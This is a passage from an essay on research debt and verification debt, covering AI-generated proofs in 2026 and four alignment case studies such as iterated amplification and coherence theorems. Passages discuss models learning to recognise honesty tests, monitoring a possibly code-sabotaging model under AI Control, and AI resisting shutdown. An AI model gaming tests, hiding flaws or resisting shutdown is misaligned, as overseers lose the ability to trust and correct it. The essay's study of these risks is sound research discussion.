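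The Lean code compiled, and mathematicians soon agreed that the result was probably correct. But James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper didn't show which parts were important, which were routine, or how the ideas connected with other work. Klowden and Tao list nearly the same things in their account of a satisfying argument. Gómez-Serrano thought the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting.

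TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI e Navier Stokes in 88 ore* describes a seminar that Camillo De Lellis, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, set up with four young researchers to read the manuscript. Later in the autumn, the group understood the general strategy well but still had many details to master. The text was hard, but these five specialists could make progress by spending weeks on it.

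Reading the paper might not explain the proof that the computer checked. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published a study showing that the Lean code didn't match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thought the code reflected a genuine solution, and that OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs. De Lellis regarded the inconsistencies as normal for work in his field and the strategy as fairly robust. The mismatch is still awkward for readers who trusted the paper because of the Lean code, since the code verifies the theorem but not every argument in the text.

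On the same day, OpenAI released 722 more papers on 372 open problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had given one unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that each solution took an average of three hours' worth of computing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), a review written four days later, reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

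Leech and colleagues estimate that 42% of the release had a complete Lean proof. Other counts differ, perhaps because people counted different things on different days. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) quotes The Economist's figure of 127 papers, while in ACS (2026) the mathematician Melissa Lee of Monash University cites OpenAI's claim to have formalized 300 main results. On any of these counts, a large part of the release had no formal check. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers, all from the unformalized part, and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this ordinary for frontier research. At the time of their review, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

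Three withdrawals out of 722 papers is not a bad record, and the main complaint was about intelligibility rather than correctness. A senior colleague of Lee's saw that one of his favorite problems had been solved, but he found the paper unintelligible. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone straight into the bin. Lee asked who should do the work of making sense of such arguments. In this report's terms, OpenAI had generated the results and done some of the verification, but had left most of the interpretive labor to its readers.

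The stages were even more clearly separate in OpenAI's next announcement. On 26 October, the company claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists spent two weeks on the proof and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they had checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the right problem. They did "not claim to fully understand" a 1,147-page version in ordinary language, which OpenAI had not yet shared.

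The most extreme case is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November as a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, he conceded that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

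Verifying the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took one day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. The hypothesis had to be stated correctly, and experts had already vetted a statement of it for Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics. The code had to compile, which dozens of people confirmed. The theorem it proved had to match the Mathlib statement exactly, which volunteers checked with two independent tools. Finally, several checkers written in different programming languages had to accept the proof. The volunteers reported full confidence that it was correct. In the closing line of their statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), they looked forward to work that would help explain the proof's new ideas.

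By 22 November, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had posted a draft guide to the proof's methods (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026). A week later, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reported that one team had compressed the code from 17 million lines to about 76,000. At one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 590 days to read the first version and under three to read the second. Lean had accepted the original, but its verdict gave no indication that nearly all of the lines were unnecessary. The short version is still code that someone has to turn into an explanation.

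### What a result is worth before people understand it

A theorem that nobody understands can still be useful. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* mentions hundreds of papers and books about what follows if the Riemann Hypothesis is true. Once the proof held up, results that had depended only on the hypothesis became theorems, and their authors didn't have to read the Lean proof. Alpöge's proof also covers the version for Dirichlet L-functions, a larger family of functions that number theorists use to study primes in regular sequences, so results that depended on that version became theorems too.

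People also built on the October release sooner than its critics might have expected. Its best-known result ruled out part of the region where exceptions to the Riemann Hypothesis could lie, and Leech and colleagues found follow-up work within days. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the timeline in Alpöge's note, which runs from one of OpenAI's announcements of 6 October to the proof of the generalized hypothesis on 16 November, less than six weeks later. Human insight played a part, since Alpöge steered Claude towards a simplified version of the problem that he understood, but this progress came before the field had digested the October papers.

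Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, was hopeful about the next step. He wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", and that work on the Riemann Hypothesis could now begin. Knowing that a statement is true helps people look for the reason, because they can stop searching for counterexamples and analyze the existing proof. Alpöge himself expected others to simplify the argument massively. On this view, the releases of 2026 were worth having even if somebody still had to explain them. In its announcement of 26 October, OpenAI similarly described its own manuscripts as raw data.

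Others thought the releases had damaged the process that produces understanding. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, argued in *Slopocalypse* that mathematicians earn credit for solving problems, but that a solved problem is only a proxy for new understanding. He thought OpenAI had grabbed as much of that credit as it could. Jordana Cepelewicz, mathematics editor at Quanta Magazine, said in a comment quoted by The Week that mathematicians pose problems because trying to solve them leads to new tools and questions, and that an AI model skips to the solution.

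This resembles Thurston's account of foliations, but on a much larger scale. He supplied answers faster than his colleagues could absorb them, and he proved theorems that they needed for their careers. There are already anecdotes of the same response. A master's student at the University of Pisa told TecnoAndroid that many students were looking towards the private sector, and The Week reports that some researchers have stopped ending their papers with open questions because they fear bots will collect them. A few months of anecdotes can't show whether mathematicians are leaving, and Thurston's field of three-dimensional spaces shows that many new results can also attract people if someone explains them.

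AI systems might do the explaining too. A model that can write 722 papers can presumably rewrite them, and Woit asked why nobody at OpenAI had even prompted one to organize the collection. If models can produce good explanations on request, the author's effort in Olah and Carter's formula falls almost to zero, and most research debt becomes a temporary nuisance.

Software such as Lean can reject a model's bad proofs, but no equivalent exists for explanations, which may be smooth, plausible and wrong about which step matters. When Lee asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile October results, it replied that the paper was a "serious hallucination". A reader who depended on AI for both the paper and the assessment of it would have no easy way to tell which was wrong. Researchers could test an explanation by its effects, such as whether its readers can solve a related problem, but that takes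 people and time.

If AI systems do most of the future mathematics, they might build indefinitely on proofs that humans haven't digested, and progress in proving theorems would no longer depend on human readers. By Thurston's standard, this would hardly count as progress. Maynard made the same objection about the Riemann Hypothesis. Almost nobody had doubted that it was true, but he said, "We really wanted to know why it was true."

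### Verification debt

The October release also left verification debt, or unfinished checking. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) attributes this debt to two pressures. AI can produce a derivation or a literature review in moments, while an expert may need days to evaluate it. The evaluation may also require more knowledge or attention than anyone involved has available.

According to Celik and Al-Hashimi, the debt begins when someone bases a later claim or decision on an unresolved claim, and it grows with each further step that depends on that claim. An unchecked idea does not create the debt by itself, and researchers can speculate freely as long as everyone knows they are speculating. Leech and colleagues describe a good example of this debt from the October release. One paper claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients,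 whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If either result fails, the proof fails until someone finds a way around the problem.

Celik and Al-Hashimi propose that research teams keep a map of their claims, sources, assumptions and tests, with links showing which depends on which. Before an important decision, an accountable person would either have the outstanding checks done or explicitly accept the risk. They don't ask for every claim to pass a test, because that would bring science to a halt. Their article is a commentary, and they don't claim that the map has already reduced errors.

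Research debt and verification debt can move in opposite directions. Before 20 November, mathematicians knew what it meant to assume the Riemann Hypothesis, and they marked the theorems that depended on it. They understood their arguments but did not yet have a proof of the premise. The volunteers who checked Alpöge's code removed that uncertainty in a day, which reduced the field's verification debt. Its research debt rose the same day, because it had acquired 17 million lines that nobody understood.

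The two debts also differ in who has to do the missing work. If a few competent people check a proof and publish how they did it, everyone else can rely on their work, so the total effort barely depends on how many others use the theorem. With research debt, every reader has to work to understand the result separately.

The two debts are connected, though, because errors easily go unnoticed in a literature that nobody has digested. Someone has to judge whether a formal statement captures the intended problem, and that takes understanding. For the Riemann Hypothesis, experts had settled the statement long before the proof arrived. It was much harder to see that the Navier–Stokes paper and its code contained different arguments, because few people understood either.

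### Whether a safety argument needs understanding

Alignment researchers have nothing comparable to Lean for most of their claims. For example, they have no agreed way to formally state the claim that a model will not deceive its users, and a proof about a simplified agent doesn't show that the real system resembles that agent. Researchers therefore check most alignment methods by experiment. They train a model with the method, measure how often it misbehaves on a set of tests, and compare the result with the results of other methods.

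AI systems can take over much of this work because the results can be scored. Suppose a company has a thousand agents search for a training method that reduces deception on such tests, and after a week one finds a complicated recipe that cuts the deception rate from 10% to 0.1%. Staff repeat the experiment and get the same figure. They have verified that the recipe works on these tests with this model, but they may have no idea why.

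Training that improves a model's score on honesty tests might have made the model more honest, or it might have taught the model to recognize the tests. The score alone doesn't show which happened, and the model's behavior after release would be very different in the two cases. Klowden and Tao make a similar point about proofs. Someone who knows which part of an argument the conclusion depends on can predict whether the argument will carry over to a new setting. A reader of a proof who lacks that knowledge misses a chance to generalize, but the theorem remains true. Alignment researchers usually need their results to hold in the new setting, because models are trained for use outside tests.

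People rely on many things they can't explain. Doctors used general anesthesia for more than a century before they had a good account of how it works, and parts of the mechanism remain uncertain. But they had enormous numbers of patients, each new patient was much like the previous ones, and patients had no reason to behave differently in a trial. Similarly, a safety argument based on testing is strongest when there are many trials, the system is stable, and failures are visible and survivable. It's weakest for a new, more capable model that may be able to detect when people are testing it.

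Another approach is to make the argument depend less on understanding the model. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues studied how to get useful work from a strong model even if it tries to hide flaws in code. They used a weaker model that they trusted to flag suspicious code, and people could review a limited amount of it. To test this arrangement, the researchers played the adversary and looked for attacks that would get through. This argument doesn't require knowing the strong model's goals, but people still have to understand the arrangement, including which attacks the weaker model would miss and whether the researchers' attacks were as clever as the strong model's would be.

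A safety argument doesn't have to explain the model fully, but it does have to give a reason to expect that the model will behave in use as it did in tests, and someone has to be able to judge that reason. If only the few people who wrote it can judge it, or only AI systems can, everyone else has to trust them. That may be acceptable for a theorem that anyone can run through an independent checker, but it is much less acceptable when the check is another argument of the same kind.

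Distillation can contribute only so much to safety, because a clear explanation can still be wrong. Explaining why a method works may help outsiders find its weak points, but if the explanation is wrong, it would make them more confident without making the system safer. Celik and Al-Hashimi warn of this illusion of understanding in research with AI, where a coherent story may go beyond the evidence for it.

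### Whether explaining is a separate activity

Some people who replied to the 2022 post "Call For Distillers" objected to the division of labor it proposed. They argued that explaining an idea well requires finding the right concepts, working out examples and discovering which assumptions matter, which researchers already do. If explaining and original research are the same activity, a field can't recruit explainers as a separate profession and should train more researchers instead.

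The objection applies fairly well to the Riemann proof. Whoever finds out why 76,000 lines can replace 17 million will probably learn something new about prime numbers, and a mathematician may have to invent concepts to make the proof readable. De Lellis and his seminar read the Navier–Stokes manuscript with the same skills they use in their own research. It would be odd to give such work to people who couldn't have done the research, and Olah and Carter came to the same conclusion about undigested ideas.

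It fits foliations less well. Thurston already had the insights that his readers lacked. He could have explained them in lectures and notes, as he later did for three-dimensional spaces, without proving anything new. A patient student who had talked to him for a few months might also have written them down. The missing work was mostly exposition, which required mathematical competence but not Thurston's level of ability.

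The cases of 2026 also show that a process can produce a result without explaining it. When the replies appeared, anyone who had proved a hard theorem almost always had some explanation of it, even if only a private one. OpenAI's October papers gave mathematicians hundreds of purported proofs for which no human had such an explanation. This is evidence that proving and explaining are different tasks, even if the same people are often best at both. A field can therefore recruit explainers for ideas that somebody already understands, but it needs researchers for the rest.

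## Four cases of research debt in alignment

Researchers often can't tell from a text whether its idea needs an explainer or more research. They may find out only when someone tries to explain it. Three such attempts in alignment, and a search for someone to make a fourth, are unusually well documented. All four cases began because readers were confused or misinformed, so they can't show how common such confusion is.

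### Iterated amplification

Developers usually train an AI system by having people judge its work, which fails once the work is too complicated for people to judge. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed making the judge more capable as the system improves. Suppose an assistant can answer any question that would take a person ten minutes. Someone with a question that would take a day splits it into small ones, gives them to many copies of the assistant, and combines the answers. Christiano calls this amplification. The person and the copies can answer harder questions than a single assistant can, but they are slow. The developers then train a new model to give the team's answers directly, which Christiano calls distillation, in the machine-learning sense. This faster model becomes the assistant in the next round.

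If the assistant starts at ability level X, amplification raises it to X + *a*, and training the faster model loses *d*, which leaves X + *a* − *d*. The method makes progress as long as *a* is larger than *d*. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned in much the same way. It searched slowly through possible continuations of a game, learned to predict which moves the search would favor, and then used its improved predictions to guide the next search. Christiano hoped his version would be safe because the team that checks each new model is stronger than the model and works in steps that people understand.

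Even specialists had trouble understanding the proposal. Alex Zhu wrote *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018) after being very confused, talking to others with similar confusions, and asking Christiano many times for clarification. When asked how his own related proposal fitted with Christiano's, a DeepMind researcher said he wasn't entirely sure, and that other people seemed to struggle with Christiano's agenda too.

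In the summer of 2019, Chi Nguyen spent about four weeks trying to reconstruct the agenda during a research fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. She had no background in machine learning, computer science or AI safety. She thought no existing account was both complete and easy to understand, and she decided to be "wrong rather than vague" so that others could see where she was mistaken. She published the document in 2020 without the revisions she had planned. Christiano had read between a third and a half of it, and she included his comments next to the passages they corrected.

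Some of Christiano's comments changed the scope of the proposal. Nguyen had written that it should prevent catastrophic mistakes, but Christiano wanted to prevent only catastrophic actions that an AI takes on purpose. She had described it as a safe version of self-play, which trains a program against itself. He said it had no particular connection with self-play and that he wanted to compete with deep learning in general. She had pictured a single system improving itself over a period that might last seconds or millennia, while he pictured developers using the method whenever they trained a model, alongside the ordinary training and for exactly as long.

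The most revealing comment was about corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it and stay in control. Nguyen had attributed to Christiano, as of April 2018, the intuition that a corrigible AI would also be trying to do what its user wants. Christiano replied, "I don't really think this is true (though I may well have said it)." Either he had changed his mind or the earlier statement had never expressed his view properly, and readers who relied on the published version had no way to know.

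This exchange supports Olah and Carter's claim that some people hold a better version of an idea than the public one. Nguyen may have misread some of what Christiano had published, so not all of the comments are evidence for it. But Nguyen, a careful reader with four weeks and access to experts, still got the method's purpose, scope and duration wrong, and its inventor could correct each mistake in a sentence or two. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, found the document more useful with the mistakes left in, because other readers had probably made them too.

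Another possible explanation is that nobody could have explained the proposal well because it was unfinished. Corrigibility had no formal definition. Christiano also wanted the team to know at least as much as the model it was checking, but he expected to change both his definition of that property and its name. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, had raised a deeper objection. If each assistant is limited but the team is brilliant, the brilliance must come from how the assistants interact, and that interaction might also produce a team that nobody can correct. Explaining the proposal better would make this objection easier to follow but wouldn't answer it. Christiano himself was only relatively optimistic. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said that even if the method isn't the answer, it probably shares subproblems with whatever turns out to matter.

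Both explanations are partly right. The unfinished parts explain why some readers still couldn't distinguish a corrigible AI from one that tries to do what its user wants, even after reading Nguyen's document. They don't explain the confusion about how long the method takes, because Christiano knew the answer. The debt there consisted of poor exposition and a public version that lagged behind his own. Nguyen reduced that debt only for the part Christiano reviewed. When a reader later asked her which texts represented Christiano's current views on corrigibility, she couldn't say.

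It is hard to trace later research to her document. By the end of 2020 researchers were comparing several versions of amplification, such as training a model to imitate the team and training it to get the team's approval, but that work had begun before she published. The clearest benefit was to readers. One had never quite understood AlphaGo Zero from Wikipedia but understood it immediately from her description.

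### Coherence theorems

An agent maximizes expected utility if it scores every outcome, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. It would choose a coin flip between outcomes worth 10 and 0 over a guaranteed outcome worth 4, because the coin flip is worth 5 on average. Agents that choose differently can make trades that leave them worse off. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a cent for each swap to a drink she prefers, and after three swaps she has her original drink and three cents less. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

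For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety generalized from examples like this. They claimed that "coherence theorems" show that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. They reasoned that advanced AI systems would avoid such strategies, and so would maximize expected utility. It then seemed to take little further argument to conclude that these systems would seek power and resist being shut down.

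*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) compares the claim with the theorems that people cited for it and finds that none of them supports it. Elliott Thornley was a philosopher at Oxford, and he wrote on the forum that his earlier work had mostly been about the moral importance of future generations.

| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms | Has nothing to do with dominated strategies |
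| Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar results from other axioms; Savage also derives the agent's probabilities | The same |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability can be led into bets that guarantee a loss | Restrict beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Covers neither preferences nor losses |
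| Complete class | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities | Assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

Completeness, one of the four axioms in the first row, requires an agent to either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Thornley points out that an agent who has to choose may still have neither attitude. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap violates Completeness, so it cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility.

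This case has a money pump too. She starts with the egg and a dollar and swaps them for the album, which she likes no less. Then she swaps the album for the egg alone, which she also likes no less, and has lost a dollar for nothing. But her preferences didn't require the second swap. She can avoid the loss by never taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down.

Thornley also shows that this rule never makes her act against her preferences, as long as they are transitive and she can see all the offers coming. Suppose she turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule goes against her preferences only if it excludes B when C is worse than B. But it excludes B only if B is worse than A, so by transitivity C is worse than A too. If she had seen both offers coming, she would have kept A.

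In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book with money-pump arguments for all four axioms. His arguments for the other three assume Completeness. His strongest argument for Completeness assumes that a rational choice depends only on what is still available, so past offers don't count. Thornley replied that even if this principle is sound for rational people, it doesn't predict what advanced AI systems will do, because developers could build a system that takes past offers into account.

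#### How the claim spread

Thornley traces the claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who said he had derived expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from axioms. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked Completeness and relied partly on a 1987 paper that assumed every axiom except the one it was defending. The appendix to *There are no coherence theorems* quotes the claim, or something close to it, from fourteen papers, talks and posts, including several by Yudkowsky, who compared a whole family of theorems to spotlights shining on the same mathematical structure.

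The difficulty of the mathematics is unlikely to explain why people missed the problem. Completeness appears in the standard statement of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and the economist Robert Aumann had published a theory of utility without it in 1962. Thornley remarked that one only had to look up the theorems to find the problem.

But Shah replied that he had already made the main point in an earlier post, which argued that coherence arguments don't show that an agent must have preferences at all. He hadn't mentioned Completeness because he thought the point was better made in plain English. He also thought it unreasonable to expect an English summary of a theorem to list every assumption. He then proved a small theorem of his own, that an agent nobody can money-pump can't have circular preferences. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem but said it fell well short of expected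 utility. By the end, Shah thought they agreed on the facts and disagreed only about whether people had been making a major error.

Other readers objected to Thornley's title because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is plainly a coherence theorem if the term covers any result that connects sensible-looking principles to a property of an agent. One critic compared the post to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because someone might reject their assumptions. He also doubted that most of the quoted writers had meant anything as strong as Thornley supposed, and he challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences.

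The critics are probably right that some of the quoted writers understood the theorems and were only summarizing them loosely. But a reader who had only the summaries would have thought that a dozen results support the same conclusion. In fact, some concern beliefs, some concern preferences, and the one that comes closest to supporting the conclusion assumes Completeness. "Coherence theorem" was a bad abstraction, in Olah and Carter's sense, because it gave all these results one name. Shah's post shows that noise also contributed, since some people in the field had seen the weakness years earlier but the strong version of the claim kept circulating.

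An undigested claim can therefore spread widely before the people who repeat it check it, although in this case someone else had already checked it. The error mattered less than the title suggests, since Shah and others thought there were separate reasons to expect advanced AI systems to pursue goals. Thornley considered coherence arguments only a moderately important part of the case that AI is dangerous.

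#### What came of the correction

Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of clarification leading to new research. Once Thornley had established that an agent can have preferential gaps without being exploitable, he could ask whether they might be useful. In February 2024 he published "The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution". An agent that prefers running to being shut down has a reason to disable its off switch, and one that prefers shutdown has a reason to press it. An agent with a preferential gap between the two, wide enough that slightly improving either option doesn't create a preference, has no reason to use resources to bring about either. He and several colleagues later tried to train simple simulated agents to behave this way, but these are still far from the powerful system his critic had asked for.

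Others went back to the mathematics. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (Wentworth, 2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth acknowledged a lot of confusion about what coherence theorems do and don't establish, then worked through a very simple setting, starting with a program that stores the results of its earlier calculations. He and David Lorell also published *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. The explanatory work remains unfinished, though. The Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page, where a newcomer might look for a summary, is a stub with a list of posts.

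### Natural abstractions

The third idea also comes from Wentworth. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting what it will do requires only a few quantities, such as its rotation speed and temperature. Wentworth proposed that such summaries are natural, meaning that very different minds, including AI systems, would settle on largely the same ones. If so, an AI system probably has internal concepts that correspond to many human ones, which would make it easier to interpret and perhaps to direct.

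He also suggested why some quantities make good summaries. One can estimate a gear's rotation speed from any small patch of it, so many parts of the gear carry the same information. The motion of a single atom is recorded almost nowhere else, and noise soon erases it. On this view, natural abstractions consist of the information that many separate parts of a system share.

Wentworth developed the theory over several years in many posts, each adding a small piece. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, a reading guide that accompanied a later review, explains that it was hard even to decide which posts to read. Most of his theorems and proofs were informal. In one post he wrote that he would mostly ignore certain subtleties and hope that a mathematician would clean them up.

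None came for about a year and a half, until Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review, *Natural Abstractions*, in March 2023 (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023). Lang had worked on it during a research training program. They met Wentworth to check that they had understood him, and they separated two claims that people often treated as one, though either could be true without the other. The universality hypothesis is that many minds learn similar abstractions, and the redundant information hypothesis is that redundancy is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. The review divides the theory into nine smaller claims, including one that abstractions form a roughly discrete set rather than blending smoothly into one another.

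#### What the review found

Dividing the theory this way showed how little of it the theorems supported. The best-known result, the telephone theorem, concerns information that passes along a chain, as in the children's game. Wentworth summarized it as showing that in the long run information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost. Chan and colleagues wrote out the first full proof, but they noted that the theorem applies only at an infinite distance, while useful abstractions apply at finite distances. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but it is lost in the noise for an observer in another galaxy.

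No theorem showed that different minds learn the same abstractions, that the abstractions are discrete, or that the summaries are small. Wentworth had once described the claim about small summaries as basically proven. The definitions also depended on how one describes a system. For example, if two particles are always on the same side of a line, their positions share information, since either one reveals which side the other is on. But physicists can also describe the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles, and these two quantities may share no information.

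The theory also had a gap in its account of what it means for two minds to have the same abstraction. It measured only how much information they share, but two minds can share all of it in forms that neither can translate. For example, an encrypted message contains the same information as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it.

The reviewers also reported errors. Wentworth had hoped to prove that distributions built on natural abstractions take a mathematically convenient form, and in 2022 he had mentioned a proof. He told the reviewers that the proof was wrong, and that he now thought there was an 80% chance the statement was false too. He also told them that the proof sketch for the first theorem in another post was incorrect, and that the theorem itself might be false.

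Explaining a theory therefore helped to check it in two ways. The reviewers found gaps by writing the claims precisely enough to compare them with the proofs, and they learned about the errors by asking Wentworth, who already knew. As with Christiano, Wentworth's private version was ahead of the public one, but here it was less optimistic, so a reader who relied on the posts would have believed in a proof that he had given up.

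#### Whether better writing would have helped

Wentworth's reply gives the strongest version of the rival explanation. He accepted many of the criticisms and conceded that he had been overexcited when he called one claim basically proven. But he defended his informality because he was still looking for the right definitions and thought it pointless to write rigorous proofs about ones he expected to replace. He said he was trying to find the right answers quickly and could worry about defensible proofs later. He also rejected the objection about the two particles, arguing that physical influences act locally, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world into parts.

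He has a good case about proofs, and the reviewers agreed that the conceptual problems should come before more formal work. But he could have marked which statements were theorems and which were hopes at any stage, without a finished theory. The reviewers worried that a reader who skimmed the posts would confuse the two. One reviewer later recalled that junior researchers had been excited about the theory, and that some had overestimated its progress. Clearer labels could have avoided this part of the debt. The rest was an undigested idea that only more research could improve, in a noisy literature.

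The review didn't end the confusion. In a later discussion, a reader was still unsure whether "the natural abstraction hypothesis" was a claim about minds or about their environments, and suggested that people stop using the phrase for a while. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) was essentially finished before its writer learned that an earlier post covered much of the same ground. A reader of *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a newer explanation of Wentworth's theory, objected that it was circular because it started from human concepts such as dogs and worked backwards to the structure of the world.

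It is hard to credit the review with much of the later research. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of alignment research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the subject full time. It lists a paper by Wentworth and Lorell on abstractions that remain stable when two minds describe the world differently. That is close to the gap about translation, but Wentworth said in his reply that he had already spent the past month on that problem. Lang, one of the reviewers, went on to co-write another listed paper, on causality between levels of abstraction.

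The same reviewer was proud of how they had divided up the claims but doubted that the review had been particularly useful, mainly because people now discussed natural abstractions much less. Wentworth was writing less about them and no longer mentored in the training program, and newer research directions had attracted attention. Another reader kept returning to the review because it was the first single post that let him explain Wentworth's work to others. The review was a good explanation, but it may have had less effect than it deserved because its readers moved on, as one would expect of a result that loses relevance quickly. It may also have helped some of them decide that the theory was less advanced than they had thought, which would count as a success even though it produced no papers.

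### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, thought the natural abstractions theory needed more learning theory, the mathematics of what a learner can find out from limited data and computing power. Infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with a researcher who posts as Diffractor, has the opposite problem. It has precise definitions and full proofs, but many readers have given up on it.

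It starts from a weakness in the usual account of rational learning. A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to a list of hypotheses about the world and updates the probabilities as evidence arrives. The standard proofs that it will learn well assume that one of the hypotheses is true. But the real world contains the learner and is far more complicated than anything the learner can represent, so none of its hypotheses will be exactly true.

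Kosoy and Diffractor allow a hypothesis to be incomplete. Suppose an agent observes a long sequence of digits in which every second digit is zero and the rest follow a pattern too complicated for it to represent. A Bayesian learner needs hypotheses that assign probabilities to all the digits, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can cover only the zeros and leave the other digits open. Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, one for each way the open part might turn out.

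Since such an agent may have no single probability for an event, it judges each action by the worst expected result across the set. Suppose it knows only that the chance of rain is between 40% and 70%. A bet that pays $100 if it rains is worth at least $40 on average, and one that pays $100 if it stays dry is worth at least $30. The agent would therefore take a certain $45 over either bet. A Bayesian who settled on a 55% chance of rain would value the rain bet at $55 and choose it over the $45.

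Most readers can follow the idea this far, but it gets harder when the agent learns something. If the agent simply updates every distribution in the set and discards the possibilities that didn't occur, it may abandon a plan that was best in advance. Kosoy and Diffractor avoid this by attaching to each distribution a quantity that records what the agent stood to gain or lose in those other possibilities. They then have to rebuild much of probability theory for these new objects, which they do with long proofs in their original series of posts, begun in 2020.

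#### The readers who gave up

The best evidence of the debt is that the theory's creators tried to hire someone to help explain it. Kosoy, Diffractor and their colleague Abram Demski advertised the job in early 2022. In the discussion of Wentworth's "Call For Distillers" that spring, one reader wrote that infra-Bayesianism might be important and addressed something he had already been thinking about, but he had "bounced off" the posts. He inferred from the job advertisement that many others had too. Another commenter put the theory first on a list of subjects that most needed explaining.

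The first reader said that he enjoyed mathematics and had nothing against rigor. He wanted technical writing in general to include motivation throughout the text, where authors tend to give it only at the beginning, and examples built from things he already understood. He also complained of constantly having to look up definitions. These complaints about exposition come from someone who wanted to read the work. But two comments and an advertisement are thin evidence, and they can't show how many people gave up or whether those people would have used the theory if they had understood it.

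Newer introductions followed. In 2023 David Matolcsi published a very non-technical explanation. He also argued that an agent built on one version of the theory could never prefer that a computation not run, even if that computation amounted to suffering. Like Chan and colleagues, he explained the theory and criticized it at about the same time. In 2025 Brittany Gelb published a series of introductory posts that begins with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, before introducing sets of distributions. Kosoy and Diffractor also restated parts of the theory for learning theorists, including results about choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are only partly predictable.

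#### Hard, or badly explained

Difficulty is a more convincing excuse for research debt in infra-Bayesianism than in the other three cases. Proving new theorems in it requires a good deal of advanced mathematics, which no introduction can replace. In another respect, the excuse is weaker than for amplification or natural abstractions, because the basic definitions and proofs already existed. A reader who only wants to know what problem the theory solves and how its agents choose needs neither the proofs nor the extra quantity. For such a reader, the barrier was mostly poor exposition, and a few pages could remove much of it.

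Another defense is that the audience is small. If only a handful of people will ever work on the theory, Kosoy and Diffractor could reasonably have spent their time on theorems and explained the rest in conversation, as three collaborators in one office would. But the audience may be small partly because the posts put people off, as Thurston's early papers on foliations did. The shortage of readers for infra-Bayesianism could equally be due to doubts about whether such abstract work will help with real AI systems in time.

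The newer introductions could eventually help distinguish these explanations. If many more people start using the theory now that it is easier to learn, poor exposition was probably holding it back. So far, the best-documented later results come from Kosoy and Diffractor themselves, who did not need the introductions.

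## What it takes to explain research well, and how attempts have fared

Most of the work of explaining a result seems to come after the explainer has understood it. One alignment researcher needed two or three hours to understand the mathematics in a single post by Wentworth. Explaining the post then took him about three days, plus about two hours of Wentworth's time, and he still thought he had used too many words for a fairly obvious point.

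### The steps, on one small idea

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is short enough to show what this work consists of. A textbook might state it as

P(S | F) = P(F | S) × P(S) / P(F)

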